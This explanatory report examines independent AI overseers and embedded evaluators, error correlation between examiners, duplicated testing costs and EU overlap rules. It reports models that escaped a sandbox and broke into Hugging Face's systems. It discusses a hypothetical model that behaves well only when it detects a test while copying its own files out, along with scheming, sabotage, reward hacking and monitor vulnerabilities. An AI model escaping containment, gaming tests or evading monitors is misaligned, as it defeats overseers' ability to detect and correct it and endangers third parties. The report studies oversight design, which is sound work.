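# The costs of independent AI overseers: repeated testing, conflicting verdicts and the choice of lenient evaluators

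## Who examines frontier AI, and why some want the examiners kept independent of one another

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies test their own models, and outside bodies test them too. In March 2026, developers began letting some outside testers work inside the company. An *overseer* is any body outside the development team that examines an AI developer or model, whether a regulator, a government institute, or a private evaluator or auditor. An *evaluator* is an overseer that tests models or checks a developer's safety claims but has no legal power over the developer.

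Debates about AI overseers usually focus on whether they are independent of the company they examine. Some people also want overseers to be independent of one another, with different staff, methods, data or funders, so that they don't all make the same mistake. An overseer can have one kind of independence without the other. For example, two nonprofits may take no money from any developer but share a donor and a set of test tasks.

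### The current overseers

The British government's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation and has no power to block a release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists both among the company's outside partners. US government scrutiny now seems to go beyond voluntary testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three frontier AI bills in Congress, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. None of the three bills would displace stronger state laws, so a developer could end up answering to federal and state overseers at once.

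In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Developers that sign the Act's code of practice commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

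Private evaluators do much of the hands-on work. METR, a nonprofit, studies what AI systems can do on their own and whether their developers could control them. In September 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal. Its *Scheming research* records a July 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, with earlier OpenAI models and pre-release versions for comparison. SecureBio focuses on biology and has a test of how much a model knows about virology.

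Some of this work covers whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chains of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a public report after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything.

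Developers choose their private evaluators. Even the Illinois law leaves the hiring of the auditor to the company under audit.

### How evaluators moved inside the companies

Until 2026 private evaluators mostly tested a model by sending it queries through a programming interface, often shortly before its release, and saw little of the company around it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for thinking this inadequate. Some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Many risks depend as much on the monitors and procedures around a model as on the model itself. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo had by then taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it was arguing for its own line of work, but the first two reasons are hard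 to dispute after the events of that summer.

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator working inside a developer with some of the access its employees have. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR's next visit followed a more serious incident. During internal testing, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them) and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

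In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions. Four concern evaluators' relations with the company. Evaluators should have no ownership ties or other significant business with it, should publish their methods and findings, should be safe from retaliation, and should see what the company's own highly privileged staff can see. The second condition in the letter concerns evaluators' relations with one another. Companies should embed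 several evaluation organisations across the main areas of risk, and should allow and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of employees. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed. So did people who lead or work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce, SecureBio and METR. They signed in a personal capacity, but their employers stand to gain work if every developer needs several evaluators.

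That same day Anthropic announced its first arrangement under the pledge, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment assessments (checks on whether a model acts as its developers intend) and tests of safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said it expected each partner to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

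The White House then included outside auditing in a broader agreement with AI developers. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) summarised its terms, under which a developer should appoint an external auditor to verify that its safety controls work, and an independent committee of its board should review the auditor's reports. As summarised, these terms call for only one auditor, so a company could keep the accord and still not meet the letter's second condition.

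On 15 October Anthropic said that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked.

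OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much narrower than Altman had promised, and Transluce does not regard its own access as employee-like. The disputes over who picks evaluators and what they may publish are part of the problem of lenient evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House SI Force ("SI" for super intelligence, the federal government's new official term for AI) has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, which makes that the next important date for the number of overseers.

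### Misses, false alarms and decorrelation

Suppose a model behaves well whenever a task looks like a test, and at other times copies its own files to a server outside the company. An overseer gives it fifty staged tasks, sees nothing wrong and clears it. Clearing a dangerous model is a *miss*. A second overseer then gives the model fifty staged tasks of its own. The model recognises those as tests too, so the second overseer very probably makes the same mistake.

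If the second overseer instead reads the logs of the model's everyday work inside the company, it has a fair chance of noticing the copied files, because the model's ability to spot tests does not hide them. Choosing this overseer over another that sets tasks is an example of *decorrelation*, deliberately making overseers differ in staff, methods, data or funding so that they are less likely to make the same mistake. Two overseers' *error correlation* is how strongly their mistakes go together, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for mistakes that always coincide.

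The log-reader will make mistakes of its own. It might take an engineer's ordinary backup for an escape attempt and object to a safe model. Such an objection is a *false alarm*, and an overseer with a different method may raise false alarms that the first would never have raised.

### Several overseers, or several questions?

In the example, both overseers examined the same model for the same danger, which is *duplication*. Under *division of labour*, each would have asked a different question, with one looking for escape attempts, say, and the other for help with biological weapons. Division of labour covers more dangers, but it gives no protection if a body misses something, because only one body checks for each danger.

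OpenAI's programme is a good place to try the distinction, since the four assessors and the company have published what each will do.

| Assessor | Main question | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and would anyone detect it? | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems |
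| METR | What misaligned behaviour arose in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests and monitors may have missed? | Snapshots of the model from that run, records of training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts |
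| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about training and alignment? | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts; reward hacking is winning the reward without doing the intended task.)

These examiners mostly do different jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review that examines OpenAI's tests more than the models they measure. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people look for one kind of misbehaviour across training, testing and internal use. If Apollo wrongly concludes that models have not attempted subversion in OpenAI's internal work, work within Transluce's remit is unlikely to correct the error.

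Apollo's and METR's remits overlap in two places. Apollo will assess the claim that training gave models no incentive to subvert their controls, while METR searches a large training run for any misaligned behaviour, including subversion. If the two teams look at snapshots from the same run, METR could find evidence against a conclusion that Apollo had accepted. The other overlap is monitoring. Apollo will assess whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, and METR has a preliminary agreement to separately assess OpenAI's monitors, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

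Goodfire is harder to classify. Its researchers study a model's internal computations, so they could re-examine METR's question with a very different method, which is a promising way to avoid repeating METR's errors. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. OpenAI therefore has four assessors, but perhaps only two questions get a real second look. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the programme as a pilot, and the overlap between assessors may grow.

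An outsider can also check a test without repeating it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate how much harm a malicious user could do with it through biology or cyberattacks. Because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment for such an experiment, OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results instead of running similar work themselves, and it changed the final procedure in response. Such a review can expose a bad design, but it is weaker at catching errors that a new experiment might reveal, because the reviewers have to take some data on trust.

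### The argument for independence

People who want several overseers have different reasons for wanting them. Charnock and colleagues recommend involving several evaluation organisations where necessary, so that together they have the expertise to cover a widening range of technical questions. This argument for dividing the labour would hold even if all the evaluators shared a funder and a way of thinking, provided each knew its own field.

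The argument for decorrelation starts with the problem of blind spots. A year before its embedded programme, OpenAI made a version of this argument, saying that outside assessors protect a developer against confirming its own beliefs, and that it wanted a diverse group of them because different organisations bring different perspectives and methods. The same reasoning applies to the assessors. An evaluator gets used to its own tests and its own picture of how models go wrong, and a colleague trained in the same place is unlikely to notice what that picture leaves out. The AI Evaluator Forum letter combines this argument with the one from expertise. Its call for evaluators across a range of risk areas is mostly about coverage, but it also calls for evaluators to share their disagreements, which makes sense only if at least two of them have examined the same thing.

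Supporters can add that the methods are new, and that while nobody has settled what an embedded evaluator should see or how it should test, relying on one evaluator means relying on one untried method. But there are rival designs. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes proposals for a market of certified assessors, as well as proposals for a single testing body or a government office that approves systems before release. It also warns that a badly built system of assessment could overlook the most consequential risks. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. More auditors working within the same scope would not have helped.

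Critics of the policy point to four drawbacks. A second overseer may require the same evidence, access and paperwork that the developer already gave the first, without examining any new question (*duplicated burden*). Two overseers may reach different conclusions about the same model on the same question (*inconsistent verdicts*). A developer that can choose among overseers or jurisdictions may pick the one it expects to be lenient (*forum shopping*). Finally, few people have the skills to examine a frontier model, so each new body may take its staff from existing ones.

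## How much protection a second overseer adds

A second overseer adds protection when it catches a dangerous model that the first one cleared. How often this happens depends on how many dangerous models each overseer misses and how strongly their misses are correlated.

### The arithmetic of two overseers

Suppose each of two overseers misses a dangerous model with probability m. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same model with probability m². Let P be the probability that both actually do miss it. Their error correlation is then

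r = (P − m²) / (m − m²).

The top of the fraction is the excess of joint misses over what chance alone would produce. The bottom is the largest possible excess, because two overseers that always err together both miss with probability m. Solving for P gives

P = m² + r·m(1 − m).

Nobody has measured m for AI overseers, so the value of 0.2 used here is only an illustration. At that value, one overseer lets through 20% of dangerous models. Two overseers let through 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 12% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, a dangerous model that gets past the first overseer has a 60% chance of getting past the second.

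A second overseer also adds false alarms. Under a *one-objection rule*, an objection from any overseer stops a model. If each overseer objects to a safe model with probability f, two overseers stop it with probability 2f − f² − r·f(1 − f), where r is the correlation between their false alarms. The table uses f = 0.1 and assumes the same correlation for false alarms as for misses.

| Overseers | Error correlation | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models stopped |
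|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 20% | 10% |
| Two | 0 | 4% | 19% |
| Two | 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two | 1 | 20% | 10% |

Correlation between the overseers' errors shrinks the benefit and the harm of a second overseer in the same proportion. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a second overseer with unrelated errors catches 16 more of the dangerous ones and stops 81 more of the safe ones. At a correlation of 0.5, it catches 8 more and stops about 40 more. Either way, the public loses about five safe models for each extra dangerous one caught, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the dangerous ones are. The second examination takes the same money and staff time whatever the correlation, but it changes fewer decisions when the correlation is high.

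### What to do with a split verdict

These results depend on the one-objection rule. Under a *one-approval rule*, a model may proceed if any one overseer approves it. Two overseers with unrelated errors would then let through 36% of dangerous models, which is worse than having one overseer.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows why the rule for combining verdicts matters, using the example of fallible reviewers who accept or reject investment projects. If two reviewers each independently accept a given project with probability p, a rule that requires both to accept it lets it go ahead with probability p². If one acceptance is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)². The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that the reviewers disagree. Both rules give the same result when the reviewers agree, so the choice of rule affects only projects with mixed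 reviews. Sah and Stiglitz concluded that such projects should go ahead only if they are profitable on average.

The same test works for AI models. If the overseers' errors are unrelated, the numbers above imply that 32 of the 100 dangerous models and 162 of the 900 safe ones would get a split verdict. About one in six models with a split verdict would be dangerous. Those odds seem a good reason to stop a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not one that would at worst be rude to users.

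A third overseer gives more choice over how many objections it takes to stop a model. If the three make unrelated errors and any one of them can stop a model, they clear 0.8% of dangerous models but stop 27% of safe ones. If two must object, they clear 10.4% of dangerous models and stop 2.8% of safe ones, so both kinds of error are rarer than with a single overseer. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) looks for the committee size and degree of consensus that best balance the two errors against the cost of more evaluation.

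Reviewers who know about each other may change their standards. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) found that when a project needs both reviewers' approval, the best policy for each is more lenient than when one approval is enough, since someone else will check the decision. This can be sensible because it reduces false alarms, but it also means that m, each overseer's miss rate, may rise when a second overseer is added, even if neither is careless. If each overseer relaxed enough to miss 30% of dangerous models, then at a correlation of 0.5 the pair would clear 19.5% of them, almost as many as the single strict overseer.

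A veto also works only if everyone who could otherwise let the project through hears about it. In AI, most objections lack legal force, so a developer that receives one favourable and one unfavourable report may decide for itself which rule applies. The table shows the protection two overseers would give if developers always obeyed an objection.

### Overlap as a safeguard in government

The case for deliberate duplication in government is older than AI oversight. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued against the usual view in 1960s public administration that having two agencies do the same job wasted money. He began with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed anyway by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau thought government could learn from that redundancy.

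Landau also relied on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau as writing that redundancy need only grow arithmetically for reliability to grow geometrically, which means that each added part divides the risk of failure again.

Jonathan Bendor, who had examined the idea for public transport in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), used car brakes as an example in the book *Parallel Systems* (1985), quoted on the website Farnam Street. If a car's brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. These figures depend heavily on the circuits being independent. By the formula above, a correlation of just 0.1 between two circuits would raise the risk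 of losing both from 1% to 1.9%.

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's theory to both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the 1986 disaster. A space agency can launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one, and extra checks that prevent the first mistake can cause the second, which is the same trade-off as in the table.

Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, summed up these writers' argument as one about insurance against random failures in individual agencies. But a flaw that two agencies share is not random, and adding a copy of the first agency does not protect against it.

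Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy*, distinguish identical backups, such as parallel lines in a military communications network, from units that do the same job differently, such as the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles in America's nuclear forces. A spare line helps if someone cuts the main one, but more missiles of the same kind will not help much if an enemy has learned to defeat them. Separate institutions may also produce similar approaches. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each had a medium-range missile programme, and a general described the two missiles as "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet".

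### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Two overseers that never communicate can still make correlated errors, because some dangerous models are harder to catch than others. Suppose four-fifths of dangerous models are easy to catch, and each overseer misses 5% of them. The other fifth can recognise a test, and each overseer misses 80% of those. Each overseer then misses 20% of dangerous models overall, and 13% get past both, which gives a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors.

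The best-known test of whether separate teams make different mistakes comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine.

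Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million new cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

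Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed. Programs written by students at different universities also shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one of the California programs failed on every one of them. If their failures had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been less than one case.

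Some of the shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Roughly half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary slips may be unique to one programmer but easy to catch in testing, so the faults that survive are disproportionately ones that many people make. If that holds for AI evaluation, a problem that gets past one competent evaluator is more likely than average to get past the next.

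In the experiment, adding a second program still reduced failures about fiftyfold. Averaged over all the programs, a single one failed on about 700 of the million cases, while a pair failed together on about 13. Independent failures would have produced less than one joint failure on average, but when failures are this rare, even a correlation of a few hundredths produces many more. AI overseers probably miss far more than one dangerous model in a thousand, and at those higher rates the correlation would have to be several tenths to remove much of the benefit of a second examination.

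The experiment's programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. The measurement problem is different for AI overseers, because few models are known to be dangerous and so there are hardly any cases on which to compare two overseers' misses.

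### When the graders are AI models

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that AI has revived interest in N-version programming by making extra versions of a program easy to produce. AI has also made extra examiners easier to add. Evaluators use language models to read transcripts and grade behaviour, and METR and Redwood relied heavily on AI agents at OpenAI. Two evaluators with different staff could therefore depend on the same model, or on two models with the same weaknesses.

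*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or a base architecture. Accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If each evaluator picks the most accurate grader available, their graders' mistakes may therefore become more alike.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote sometimes overruled models that had the correct answer. An overseer can do better than a vote if someone investigates a lone objection, although 15 graders may raise many false alarms.

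The 87% figure describes which wrong answer the models choose, so it is not an error correlation like those in the table. A verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" has only one possible wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that is more useful for overseers. It takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For the two overseers with m = 0.2, that share would be 11% if their errors were unrelated and 43% if the correlation were 0.5.

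Forecasting gives a figure closer to r. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Unlikely events must account for some of the models' correlation, because they make every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction, but they affect human forecasters too. If the figures carried over to safety verdicts, which is very uncertain, and two AI graders each missed 20% of dangerous models, about 16% of dangerous models would get past both. For two people with the same individual miss rate and a correlation of 0.2, about 7% would get past both.

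GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may err differently. But newer models are more accurate, and in the 2025 study more accurate models made errors that were more alike. Two evaluators that both rely on AI graders should at least use models from different developers and have people check some of the transcripts that both graders passed.

### Shared funders, staff and methods

AI evaluators have closer ties than the students in Virginia and California, who had no common employer and no future job that depended on the answer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators, and found the same names recurring on boards and elsewhere. For example, a METR board member and former METR chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce,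 another of OpenAI's assessors.

The members also have financial ties. Bak-Coleman traces many of them to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has paid for much of the work on AI safety. Some of the billionaires behind those charities also invest in AI companies. Bak-Coleman mainly objects that this leaves evaluators too close to the industry, but sharing donors could also make them too close to one another. A donor's favourite theory of how AI goes wrong may shape what several organisations look for, and they may all be reluctant to publish something that would upset the donor.

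The Forum's standard for independence is called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that it covers whether an evaluator's staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or have a job offer. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. If people at several evaluators hope to work for the same few developers, they all have a reason to be lenient, and they will tend to miss the same problems.

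*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and says it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

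That reply is a reasonable defence of individual evaluators but a weak defence of having many of them, because if nearly all the qualified people come from the same few places, a fourth or fifth organisation may add little that is new. However, the critics have documented shared ties, and nobody has shown how far those ties produce shared mistakes. Different ties may even lead to opposite mistakes. Hopes of a job at Anthropic would make an evaluator more likely to miss a danger, while a donor who fears AI catastrophe might make it more likely to raise a false alarm. If every evaluator were too fearful, a one-objection rule would stop too many safe models but let few dangerous ones through.

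Hiring from outside the network would help with some of this. Accenture, which Anthropic is paying, presumably has many staff with no link to effective altruism. But the Knight and Leveson experiment suggests that new people are not enough when everyone faces the same hard cases with the same kind of test. Methods can be too similar across the whole field. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out things like how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Booz Allen sells its own evaluations, so it has an interest in finding fault with the others.

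Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by working out how their components might all fail together and changing the designs to prevent it. Overseers could be decorrelated in the same way, by choosing a second evaluator for its ability to catch what the first would probably miss. This is easier for a small community than finding new experts, since two people who trained together can still examine different evidence, such as staged tasks and internal logs. If the second overseer were strongest where the first was weakest, the correlation between their misses could fall below zero. If each missed 20% of dangerous models, a correlation of −0.25 would mean that they never missed the same one.

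## The cost of repeated testing and reporting

A developer pays for a second overseer whether or not that overseer catches anything the first one missed. Some of the money pays for a new examination of the model, and the rest is spent on supplying the same material again.

### What the developer pays for again

For a developer, being examined means paperwork, staff time, computing, delay and some security risk. Part of each burden arises only once, however many overseers there are, and part recurs with every new overseer.

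| Cost | Paid once | Paid again for each overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Writing the safety policy and risk assessments | Filling in forms, answering follow-up questions, checking draft reports for trade secrets |
| Staff time | Building a secure way for outsiders to use the model | Briefing and supporting each team |
| Computing | Producing transcripts that several overseers can read | Running each overseer's own tests |
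| Delay | The time the slowest overseer needs, if all work at once | The full length of each examination, if they take turns |
| Security | Setting up access controls and logs | The chance that one more team leaks something |

If F is the cost paid once and c is the cost paid for each overseer, n overseers cost F + nc. For example, suppose F is $800,000 and c is $200,000. One overseer then costs $1 million and two cost $1.2 million, not $2 million. The duplicated cost is at most $200,000, and it is less if the second overseer asks anything new.

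How long examinations delay a release depends mostly on scheduling. Two three-week examinations delay it by six weeks if one follows the other, and by three if they run at the same time, though the developer then needs enough engineers to help both teams at once. An examination that isn't tied to a release, like METR's company-wide reviews, need not delay one.

Security risk is the burden most certain to grow as more outside teams gain access, because a single leak can do serious damage. If each team independently had a 2% chance of leaking something serious in a given year, the chance of at least one such leak among four teams would be nearly 8%. Developers can reduce this risk by controlling how outsiders work. Under the audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict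 their copying and note-taking. These limits make a leak less likely, but they also slow the audit and take up more staff time.

### The same test twice, or two tests for one danger

Suppose two government institutes each give a model the same 600 questions about virology. If both do the work properly, the second learns nothing it couldn't have learned from the first. The developer pays for the access and computing twice.

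Even so, the repeat can catch mistakes in how a test was run. The first institute might have tested the wrong version of the model, or left on a safety filter that made the model refuse questions it could have answered. Two very different scores would prompt someone to look for the reason. The repeat is less likely to catch a mistake if the second institute uses the first one's software, which may contain the same fault.

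An institute can catch such errors without repeating the whole test. If a fault spoils 5% of the answers at random, rerunning 60 of the 600 questions has about a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled answer and takes a tenth of the computing. A partial rerun would often miss a fault confined to two or three questions, but a fault that small would rarely change the verdict.

Suppose the second institute instead recruits people with no laboratory training and measures how far the model helps them plan an experiment. This test covers the same danger as the quiz but can reveal things the quiz could not. A model might do badly on the quiz because it recognises that it is being tested, yet patiently help someone who seems to be an ordinary user. The second test needs more computing and staff time, but it makes the institutes' results less correlated. Only the work around the test is repeated,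 such as the confidentiality agreement, the security checks and the description of the model. A developer that wants to save money without losing protection should try to reuse that work rather than the tests themselves.

### What examinations cost, and who pays

For frontier models, staffing gives a rough idea of the cost. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI takes 24 person-months, not counting the OpenAI employees who help. That is about 35 times as much work as METR's three-week, one-person assessment at Anthropic, so counting overseers is a poor way to estimate the burden on a developer. The billions planned for Anthropic's deal with Accenture are an investment in a whole partnership, so they don't show what it costs to examine a model.

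The European figure that industry quotes comes from an interested party, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to spare machinery makers from complying with both the AI Act and their existing safety law. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year, which presumably includes one-off setup costs. This was a forecast, since the AI Act's main duties for such products had not yet begun to apply. It also covers only companies that build AI into machines, so it can't be used to estimate what a second evaluator costs OpenAI.

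Different laws impose the cost on companies of different sizes. The American state laws on frontier AI put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If a company at that threshold spent $1 million a year on one state's law, that would be 0.2% of its revenue. Europe's product rules apply to much smaller firms. DIGITALEUROPE says that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized businesses or growing start-ups. At a company with a few dozen employees, preparing a second set of documents may well take a noticeable share of the engineers' time.

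Repeated reporting also burdens deployers, the organisations that use AI systems built by others. Some of them have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights after writing a similar assessment under data protection law. EU legislators have now let them refer to or copy the relevant parts of the earlier assessment. This is a good model for reducing duplicate work, because deployers must still answer every question but do not have to repeat their answers.

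### One product under two European laws

That change was part of a wider attempt to reduce overlap. Many of the AI systems that the AI Act covers are built into products that have safety laws of their own. A manufacturer of medical software that reads scans, for instance, has to comply with both the AI Act and the law on medical devices. An annex to the Act sorts these product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. For products covered by Section A laws, the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. For those covered by Section B laws, the product law governs, and the EU writes AI requirements into it.

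The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Machine makers will still have to address AI risks, because the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The makers therefore avoid a second set of rules but must still do most of the work it would have required. How much of the €600,000 they save depends on whether most of that cost came from the work itself or from having to follow a second set of rules.

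Medical devices stayed on Section A. The industry's trade association had wanted a single route through device law, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), and the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the European Parliament had proposed moving devices to Section B as well. Device makers got smaller concessions:

- A manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in device law, and the AI requirements form part of that assessment.
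- The Commission must ask Europe's standards bodies for standards that help a manufacturer comply with both laws at once, partly to avoid repeated testing and documentation.
- The Commission can switch off particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal or better protection.

The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will lift, a year before the high-risk rules for these products take effect. After the May deal, Euronews (2026) warned that follow-up acts of this kind often come long after the problems they are meant to fix.

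It is hard to judge how much of the overlap for medical devices is duplicated work. EU legislators reasoned that the AI Act deals with dangers particular to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and so complements product law without repeating it. If that is right, most of the extra work covers risks that product law does not. But they also accepted in the same regulation that product law sometimes provides the same protection already, which is why the Commission can now remove duties. Its list should show roughly where the duplication is.

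In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital-rights group EDRi opposes the deal as a rollback of safeguards. It objects that the machinery change moves AI in machines away from the AI Act's general rules and towards rules for one industry. The regulation calls for consistent protection, so whether this objection holds will depend on the new machinery requirements the Commission writes. EDRi also objects to a change that had little to do with duplication. A company that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it works in a high-risk area, must still enter the system in a public database but can now give less information. This makes it harder for researchers and affected people to check the decision. The company must still write the full assessment, and authorities can still ask for it, so the company saves little, while outsiders lose evidence they had no other easy way to get.

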